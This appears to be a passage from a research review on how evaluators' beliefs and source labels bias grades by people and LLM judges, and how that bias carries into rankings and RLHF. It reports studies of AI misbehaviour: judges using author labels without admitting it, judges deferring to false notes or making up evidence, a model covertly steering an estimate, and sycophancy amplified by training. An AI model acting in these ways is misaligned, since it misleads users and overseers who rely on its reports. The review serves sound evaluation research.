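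In the first experiment, differences between raters accounted for more of the variance in overall quality (29%) than differences between texts did (19%). The figures for the three kinds of empathy were similar, at 27% to 32% for raters and 19% to 22% for texts. However, the rater share measures only how generous each person was in general, because the statistical model has no random slopes. The remaining variance, about half of the total, combines random error with individual raters' reactions to particular texts.

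In both of Festor and colleagues' experiments, participants with a more positive attitude to AI gave higher ratings on all four measures. Their beliefs about AI may have raised their ratings, or they may simply be lenient raters who like most things. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether attitudes made more difference to ratings of texts labelled as AI than to ratings of texts labelled as human, but Festor and colleagues report only the overall association.

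### Attitudes to AI and catching its mistakes

Researchers can more easily tell whether an attitude does harm when the task has right answers. In a preregistered experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they could control which ones were wrong. Participants saw ten tables and accepted or rejected the figure with each. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

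People who were sceptical of AI did better because they accepted fewer wrong figures. The association remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance.

But sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, so they may simply have had a lower threshold for saying that the AI was wrong. Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, and four of those had wrong figures. If sceptics rejected 10 percentage points more of both the correct and the wrong figures, their accuracy would rise by 1.4 points (10 × 4/7 − 10 × 3/7). If only one figure in ten were wrong, the same habit would lower their accuracy by 8 points. A company that hired sceptics to check a fairly reliable system might therefore end up with worse data.

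The researchers could not randomise attitudes, but they did randomise people's first experience of the system. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. It is a little surprising that people's general opinion of AI predicted how they checked this system's work, while its record on the first three figures did not. Some participants may have missed the early mistakes, in which case those mistakes could not have lowered their trust. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules.

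### Names and nationalities shown to LLM judges

Information about who wrote a text also affects LLM judges' ratings. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. In one condition, the prompt gave no information about the author. In the others, it attributed the statement to a particular model, an unspecified model or person, or a person from China, France or the United States.

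When the prompt gave no source, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Agreement fell for all four judges when the prompt named "a person from China" as the author. DeepSeek Reasoner, the one Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.2 percentage points. On three topics in international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

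Three of the 24 topics account for roughly half of DeepSeek's average drop in agreement. Its agreement fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on Gaza, which implies a fall of about 51 points on the third topic, Taiwan's sovereignty. Because the result depends so heavily on a few topics, the very large number of ratings makes it look more general than it is.

Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but in one of their examples DeepSeek may instead have penalised a mismatch between the author and the opinion. It gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The researchers could test this explanation by attributing statements from both sides of the Taiwan dispute to a Chinese author. A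 bias against Chinese people would lower the scores for both sides, while a penalty for mismatches would lower only the scores for statements in favour of independence.

Model names have similar effects. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to grade a file of answers. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to several models. Both agents gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models. Claude Code also scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 above those labelled GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Since these preferences were opposite, the agents can't both have been following the models' true reputations. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

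### Do judges mention the label?

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer could catch such biases by reading the judge's explanations. The study used six models and 100 pairs of texts from each of two datasets, one of factual answers and one of short stories. The judge picked the better text of each pair and briefly explained why. The prompt included an invented label for each text, such as "written by a human author", and the researchers ran every pair again with the labels swapped.

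The table shows results for the stories. The first number in each cell is how many percentage points more often the judge chose a story when it had the favoured label, and the number in brackets is the percentage of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge | Human over LLM | Written in 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0) | 16 (0) | 8 (1.5) |
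| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 (0) | 9 (1) | 19 (3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 (1.5) | 31 (0) | 35 (6.5) |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 (0) | 29 (5) | 74 (13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 (0) | 71 (0) | 65 (1.5) |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 (0) | 14 (0) | 46 (5.5) |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on the supposed date of a story, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. Labels for the author's gender had small effects in both directions, no larger than chance could produce with 100 pairs.

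Explanations can also mislead by mentioning a label that had little effect. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, yet swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. So whether an explanation mentions a label is weak evidence of whether the label affected the choice.

The prompt's format may have encouraged omissions, because it asked for only a brief reason and listed it after the verdict, so the judge had already chosen a text before it began to explain. All six models are also old, but Betley and colleagues found that the more recent coding agents they tested mostly gave users no sign of having used the model names either. Sun and colleagues describe the way LLMs adjust their scores as consistent and traceable, but a researcher could trace it better by swapping the labels than by reading the reasons.

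### A false note from an expert

Developers may give an LLM judge tools to check an AI agent's work, for example by running software the agent has repaired or querying a database it has reorganised. A judge with these tools should have less need to rely on anyone's opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using four judges and five sets of tasks whose completion a program could check.

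In one task, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. The researchers then added a note to the prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found some requirements unmet. The judge again confirmed the 200 rows, but scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

To see how common this was, Brown and colleagues had each judge grade every item three times without a note and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note that contradicted the verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. Even a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%. In four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success.

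In this part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given failed attempts and a list of possible errors, and marked the ones it found. It marked many more errors when a note stated that the work contained a certain kind of error than when the note was a request to check for that error. The effect was also larger when the wording was "definitely" rather than "might", and when the note came from a domain expert rather than another LLM judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had no more effect than filler of the same length. The judge was therefore swayed by someone else's conclusion, so a developer who wants a suspicion checked would do better to phrase it as a question.

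Brown and colleagues also studied how judges came to reverse correct verdicts. In 67% of these reversals by Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by the larger Claude Opus, the judge investigated as before, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. The two open models more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence. The percentages are rough because three language models classified the reversals, and one of them, Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges under study.

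The notes sometimes helped, because they also contradicted the judge when it was wrong. The table shows how four safeguards changed both effects for Sonnet 4.6.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Instructions to cite evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% |
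| Second pass to review failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

Brown and colleagues stress that the most effective safeguards also remove most of the benefit. A fairly accurate judge is still better off with them. If the judge is right 90% of the time on its own, contradictory notes lower its accuracy by 13 percentage points without a safeguard (0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 30) and by about 3 points with the one-line warning. The researchers wrote the warning for this kind of note, though, so it might work less well against other cues.

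### When a source's reputation is evidence

Some of these shifts may be reasonable. Brown and colleagues say their note has no bearing on the correct verdict, and they know this because they wrote it to contradict the judge. The judge didn't have that information. An expert had apparently looked at the same work and disagreed, which is normally a reason to be less sure.

How much less sure depends on how reliable each of them is. Let a be the probability that the judge is right, going by its own checks, and r the probability that the reviewer is right. If their errors are unrelated, then once they disagree:

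odds that the judge is right = [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − r) / r]

If the judge and the reviewer are each right 90% of the time, the judge would be wrong in half of their disagreements. At that rate, Sonnet 4.6's response to the note would do more good than harm, since the note led it to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts and overturn 18% of its correct ones. But a judge that has just counted 200 rows should be nearly certain. If it is right 99% of the time and the reviewer 90%, its confidence should drop only to 0.92. If we read the judge's scores as probabilities of success, a drop to 0.70 would make sense only if the reviewer were right about 98% of the time, and a verdict of failure only if he were right more than 99% of the time.

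Reputation is therefore most useful where the evaluator can't check the output. A rater judging an unsourced medical claim has good reason to care whether a doctor made it. It is fair to doubt a factual answer about science because it dates from 1950, but it is hard to see why that date should make a short story worse. In Festor and colleagues' study, one item asked whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations. A reader who learns that the author is a language model can reasonably give a lower rating, because the question is about the author. The overall quality item asked whether the reader would be satisfied with the advice, which is the same under either label.

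Even reliable information about a source can bias grades meant to measure it. Suppose graders correctly believe that a highly ranked model usually gives better answers, so they add half a point to any answer labelled with its name. If those grades feed into the next ranking, the model gets credit for its old rank as well as its new answers, and a better new model will take longer to overtake it.

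### Views on AI risk and verdicts of deception

A grader's opinion of AI might matter most when she must decide whether a model deceived someone or pursued a goal its developers didn't intend. None of the experiments described so far tests this. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes to AI and automation, and Festor and colleagues measured attitudes to AI's future and potential, but neither study had people judge deception. It is still unclear whether graders who worry about AI risk see more misalignment in the same transcript than graders who don't.

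The closest results suggest that worried graders might reach different verdicts from other graders. The sceptics in Beck and colleagues' study were quicker to say that the AI was wrong, and the LLM judges in Brown and colleagues' study found more errors after someone asserted that there were errors. But a difference in verdicts would not show that worried graders misread the evidence. They might agree with other graders about how likely deception is but flag it at a lower probability, because they think a missed case is much worse than a false alarm.

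A good test would therefore ask graders for a probability as well as a label. Researchers could survey graders' views on AI risk some weeks in advance, then show them a mix of transcripts from models trained to hide a goal and from matched models without one. Because the researchers would know which models had a hidden goal, they could see whether worried graders detect deception better or just report it more often. They could also tell a random half of the graders that the model had been caught lying before, to separate the effect of graders' lasting opinions from the effect of what they are told.

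In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue that confirmation bias and groupthink are more likely in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, because most people in the field are worried about AI and belong to a small, close-knit community. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers read human abilities into the animals' behaviour, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory to test, and research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

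This is a reason to check the findings carefully, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong. People who doubt that AI is dangerous, or who sell it, have leanings too. Whether an anecdote is enough evidence also depends on the claim. A single genuine transcript of a model switching off its own monitoring would show that the model can do so, but not how often it does or why. Researchers who study AI also have an advantage over those who studied apes, because they can run the same model a thousand times and change one detail.

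Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots there are on all the world's giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was at most 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 decided to ignore the bet, arrived at 54 million, and then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. One such run could be a coincidence, but the researchers also reversed the rule, and most of the models they tested gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause.

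That comparison establishes a bias but doesn't settle whether Claude was dishonest. Betley and colleagues call a bias covert if a user who took the model's statements at face value would wrongly think the answer unbiased. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. They make a stronger claim when they attribute the bias to the model's values and call it a form of misalignment, and a reader's view of AI may well affect whether she accepts that description. Measuring covertness also involved judgement, because Betley and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify whether each model, including other Claude models, had disclosed its bias.

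## What belief effects do to scores, rankings and training data

Developers usually average many evaluators' grades into a score, rank models by their scores, and train new models on the results. If most of the evaluators share a belief, its effect on their grades persists through each of these steps.

### The same answers with a different pool

In the invented two-group example, group A preferred answer X by 0.8 points and group B preferred answer Y by 0.4. If a share w of the raters comes from group A, X's average lead is:

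lead = 0.8w − 0.4(1 − w) = 1.2w − 0.4

| Raters from group A | X's lead over Y |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 30% | −0.04 |

The ranking reverses when group A makes up less than a third of the raters, even though the answers and each rater's judgements stay the same.

Recruiting more people from the same pool leaves the bias in place and makes the researcher more confident in a wrong number. With 1,000 independent ratings of each answer and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the lead is about 0.054 (the square root of 2 × 1.2² / 1,000), so the pool with 70% from group A gives a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.55. If both groups are equally biased, X is really better by 0.20, which is outside that interval. With only 100 ratings of each answer, the interval would be 0.11 to 0.77, which includes 0.20. With 10,000, it would narrow to 0.41 to 0.47.

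The same thing happens to close rankings. In the pool with 30% from group A, Y's lead of 0.04 looks like a tie with 1,000 ratings of each answer. With 10,000 ratings of each, the same lead is 2.4 standard errors from zero, and a leaderboard would show Y as significantly better.

The ranking can reverse like this only when the two models' scores are close. Changing group A's share from 70% to 30% moves the lead by 0.48 points, so a model that led by one point in the evenly split pool would stay ahead in both of the other pools. In HUMAINE, where most conversations were about everyday subjects, the rankings depended little on the raters' politics.

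### Why agreement doesn't reveal a shared bias

Kappa and similar agreement statistics, which researchers often report to defend their ratings, can't detect an error that all the evaluators share, as with the PoliticsBench judges. If every evaluator adds 0.6 points to X, the differences between their ratings stay the same.

Shared errors become visible when the items have known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine LLM judges on a panel were wrong about 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total. If the judges had made their errors independently, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

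effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. The judges also shared a tendency to choose the label "contradiction" too often. This accounted for about half of the mistakes on the items that every judge got wrong, although "contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of items.

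*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Ten unanimous verdicts also count for fewer than ten independent ones, because judges whose errors are correlated also tend to be right together. A researcher who collects ten verdicts on each of 100 pairs of answers and analyses them as 1,000 independent votes will therefore get an interval that is much too narrow.

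Using the effective number of judges would correct the width of that interval but not its centre. If the judges all favour one side, the corrected interval is wider but still centred on the wrong value.

### From raters' preferences to sycophantic models

When a model is trained on ratings, it learns to aim for their average, including any bias in it. Sharma and colleagues found early evidence of such bias in 2023, when they analysed existing preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. A model trained on these preferences can become sycophantic.

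This result concerns the user's beliefs, but the rater is often someone else. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives two reasons why a rater might favour an answer that endorses a user's mistake. She may find the answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the mistake, or she may believe the same thing. Only the second is a belief effect as defined here. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if this effect matters much, models will become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers. Voters on chatbot leaderboards usually do both, so the conjecture is worth testing.

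Their main contribution is to work out how training amplifies a small preference. RLHF usually rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp[β · r(x, y)]

Here π_base is the original model's probability, r is the reward, and β is how strongly the developer optimises for it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model is equally likely to agree with it or correct it. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives that answer a reward log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correction. After training, the odds of agreeing are 1.5^β, so the model agrees 60% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 5.

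When β is small, the direction of the change depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, which can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing answer competes with ten corrections. Raters choose it 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is very good. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so light training would make the model less sycophantic.

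Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more candidates and keeping the one with the highest reward made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others.

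The correction received a higher reward in most cases. Even so, a model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it. The experiment used reward models and no raters, so it can't show whether raters' beliefs caused the sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they don't test it. A developer would need to reliably detect agreement and know which of the users' beliefs are false.

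### Training on liberal and conservative feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether raters' politics affect a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts related to gender, then trained copies of seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from either liberals or conservatives, with the same number of ratings from each group.

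Models trained on feedback from liberal raters scored higher on emotional awareness, by 0.049 (p = 0.010), or about five percentage points. The raters' political group made no significant difference to toxicity. The effect on emotional awareness is small, but it shows directly that changing the raters can change the model.

It is harder to explain why the models trained on liberals' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness, because conservatives had rated the original responses higher on it than liberals had. The training method learns from comparisons between responses, so a group's tendency to give higher ratings overall may not have affected the models. The difference could also come from GPT-4o-mini, which scored the trained models. If its scoring is closer to the liberal raters' standard, models trained on their feedback would score higher even if each model had learned its own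 group's standard equally well. Ali and colleagues report 85% agreement between GPT-4o-mini and human experts, but the experts could share the same leaning. New liberal and conservative raters could test this explanation by grading both sets of models.

### Unstable preferences are a different problem

Raters can also distort training data when they have no stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for the same sabotage of a nuclear reactor. Across pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

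Their finding that dropping inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts rests on another measure:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a harm theme / variance expected from a random selection of her scores

A rater who considers one privacy prompt harmless and another serious will have a high value on this measure, though she may be right about both. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish instability from the ability to tell similar prompts apart.

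The effect of filtering also looks smaller in the detailed results. The 13-point shift in mean ratings is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent raters flipped 17 labels, and using only the less consistent ones flipped 11. If the simulation used all 150 prompts in the dataset, PluriHarms, those flips are 11% and 7% of the labels, and the published 18.6% is close to their sum. Panels drawn from random halves of the raters would show how many flips to expect by chance.

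The more consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The limits of the scale may contribute to this correlation, because someone who rates nearly every prompt in a theme between 90 and 100 has little room to vary.

The measure does not capture belief effects, since a rater in group A who always favours X would pass any test of consistency. In PluriHarms, raters' political views did not significantly predict their inconsistency, so dropping inconsistent raters would probably leave a politically lopsided pool about as lopsided as before. Dropping them could also discard thoughtful raters who draw fine distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

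### Raters under strain

Something temporary can also shift many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long hours on distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. This concerns a rater's condition rather than her beliefs, but the arithmetic is the same. If a share f of the ratings comes from people in that state, and the state raises their probability of choosing an answer by δ, the average probability becomes:

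p = p₀ + f · δ

With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk then add correlation between raters, who often work in teams with the same employer, schedule and material. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each team, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The three-point shift is the same with or without the correlation, so hiring raters who never meet would not remove it.

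They also describe a weakness in how developers check reward models. Developers usually test whether the model predicts ratings they held back from training. If those ratings come from the same pool as the training ratings, learning the pool's bias will make the model's predictions more accurate.

Nobody has tested the framework on real preference data. The values of f, δ and the correlation are illustrative, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, with little from people who compare chatbot answers. The planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of Tulu 3. It could show whether the measures work, but not whether raters' strain caused any differences between the versions. To test for causation, researchers would need companies' records of what each rater had seen and when, or an experiment that varies the working conditions.

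### What each remedy removes

Blinding removes the effect of expectation cues. A grader who can't see a model's name can't add half a point for its reputation, unless she recognises its style. But her beliefs about the answer's content can still affect her score. Republicans in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall perceived more left-wing slant than Democrats did, although nobody saw the models' names.

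A balanced pool keeps the mix of raters from depending on who happened to sign up. Reweighting can correct the mix afterwards, but the more lopsided the pool, the less precise the result. If 700 of 1,000 raters came from group A, weighting the groups equally would raise the standard error of X's lead only from 0.054 to 0.059. If 950 came from group A, the 50 raters from group B would have to represent half the population, and the standard error would rise to 0.12. Those 50 may also be unusual members of their group, which no weighting can correct.

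Equal weights aren't neutral either. They give X a lead of 0.20, which is right only if the two groups are equally biased. If only one group is biased, the lead is off by 0.6. For questions of value, choosing the weights means choosing how much each group's views count. A developer could reasonably weight the groups by their share of the system's expected users, or give more weight to people the system could harm.

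Panels of different LLM judges remove errors peculiar to one model, but they help less than their size suggests because the judges also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove these shared errors. Model family did matter on one dataset, but the ten judges there were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones. Weighting votes by confidence won't help if the confident judges share the mistake, and it changed few verdicts in Carro and colleagues' debates.

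Reporting results by group stops an average from hiding an error, though it doesn't remove the error. A reader who sees a preference of 0.8 for group A and −0.4 for group B knows that the average of 0.20 describes neither group. Each group needs enough raters for its result to be informative. With 300 ratings of each answer from group B, the standard error of its preference is 0.10.

The equivalent in training is to keep the disagreement in the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that standard reward models preferred one answer about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed, even if the training data included every rater's choice. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer were better at telling pairs on which raters disagreed from pairs on which they agreed.

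Ali and colleagues also trained models to be less toxic, using different ways of combining ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 on their measure when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, 0.158 when they used majority votes, and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings. Keeping only unanimous ratings left far less data, because raters disagreed about 85% of the responses. Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer, since both give at most one label per response. Averages probably did better because they keep some information about how strongly the minority disagreed.

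Much of the ordinary disagreement between raters seems to come from differences in how they understand the task, which narrower rubrics remove. Zhang and colleagues examined two preference datasets where raters disagreed on 39% and 24% of the pairs, and classified 50 disagreements from each by hand. Different preferences about answer length contributed to about 40% of these disagreements, ambiguous prompts to about 20%, and errors in the answers to 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. Instructions that specify the intended reader and the right amount of detail would settle many of these cases.

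A rubric reduces belief effects only if it replaces a vague judgement with one that leaves less room for opinion. "Does the reply cite a study that supports its claim?" leaves less room than "Is the reply convincing?", but it measures something narrower. Telling evaluators to ignore their opinions does little, judging by the students in Lord's 1984 follow-up and the LLM judges in Zahraei and colleagues' study.

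Rubrics for LLM judges often include worked examples, which can bias the judge. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a small judge four examples and varied how many ended in acceptance. On one set of questions about videos, the judge accepted 55% of answers when two examples ended in acceptance and 86% when three did. People accepted 56.5%. The examples with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types, but Ahmad and colleagues found a weaker effect in the same direction with single examples.

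### Correcting an LLM judge with human grades

A developer can use a small number of human grades to correct a large number of LLM grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for yes-or-no labels:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the label is "harmful". Then p is the share of outputs that the judge flags, q₁ is the share of harmful outputs that it flags (its sensitivity), and q₀ is the share of harmless outputs that it passes (its specificity). People grade a subsample to estimate q₀ and q₁. The corrected share of harmful outputs is θ.

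For example, if an LLM judge flags 24% of 10,000 outputs, and in the subsample it flags 80% of the outputs that people call harmful and passes 90% of those they call harmless, the corrected rate of harmful outputs is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%.

The formula assumes the human labels are correct. Suppose the graders in that example all came from group A, and that people in group B are less likely to call an output harmful. The table shows the results if each group grades the subsample, scaled to 1,000 outputs.

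| Per 1,000 outputs | Group A's grades | Group B's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Called harmful by people | 200 | 120 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 160 | 102 |
| Called harmless by people | 800 | 880 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 80 | 138 |
| Total flagged by the judge | 240 | 240 |
| Corrected rate of harm | 20% | 12% |

The judge flags the same 240 outputs in both columns. With group B's grades, its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity 84.3%, and the corrected rate is 12%. For each group, the formula returns the rate that the group would have given if it had graded everything. It corrects for differences between the judge and the human graders but keeps any bias the graders have. A larger subsample from group A would make the estimate of 20% more precise, even if the true rate were 12%.

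The correction also adds uncertainty. With 500 human grades, the standard error of the 20% estimate is about 2.1 percentage points, mostly because q₀ and q₁ are themselves estimates. If the 500 grades were a random sample, using them alone would give a standard error of 1.8 points. The researcher can get a more precise estimate than either by multiplying the share of outputs the judge flagged by the proportion of those that people called harmful, doing the same for the unflagged outputs, and adding the two products. This also gives 20%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

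The published formula is more useful when the human grades come from an earlier set of outputs with a different rate of harm. But it then assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new outputs as on the old ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail when one human-graded set is used for several models, and that small sets make the corrected results unstable.

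Ahmad and colleagues' published error counts show how badly the correction can fail. With one balanced set of examples, the judge accepted 63% of the answers that people accepted and 46% of those that people rejected. Its overall acceptance rate was almost right because its errors cancelled out. The formula's denominator is the difference between those two rates, only 0.17, so any error in p becomes about six times as large. Applying these rates to the same judge after it has seen the skewed examples gives a corrected acceptance rate of more than 200%, which is impossible. A developer who changes the judge's prompt therefore needs new human grades.

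### What a report should disclose about its evaluators

Readers can't tell which of these errors affect a score unless the report describes who did the grading. For human raters, it should include how the researchers recruited them, how many there were, how many items each one graded, and which raters the researchers excluded and why. The raters' party or age helps, but a report on answers about gun control should also include their views on gun control and whether they gave those views before or after grading.

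A report that uses LLM judges should give the exact model version and the full prompt, including any persona and worked examples, and say whether the researchers presented the answers in both orders. Whether the evaluators are people or models, the report should state what information they had about the source of each answer. If the researchers corrected the scores, they should describe the people who graded the subsample as fully as they would a main panel, because those people's views carry over into the corrected scores.

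Researchers should report results with an interval that allows for repeated grading by the same evaluators, and give separate results for groups that might disagree. The framework from Dubois and colleagues can estimate both. Researchers should also report agreement statistics as evidence of reliability, but they need another check for shared bias, such as items with known answers or pairs of texts that differ only in which side they support.

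The most useful practice is to publish every rating with the rater's survey answers and an anonymous code, provided that nobody can identify the rater from them. Developers often publish only the combined labels. The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied were first published that way, and the public version of one left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most. With the individual ratings, a reader who thinks that 70% was the wrong share for group A can try another and see whether X still wins.
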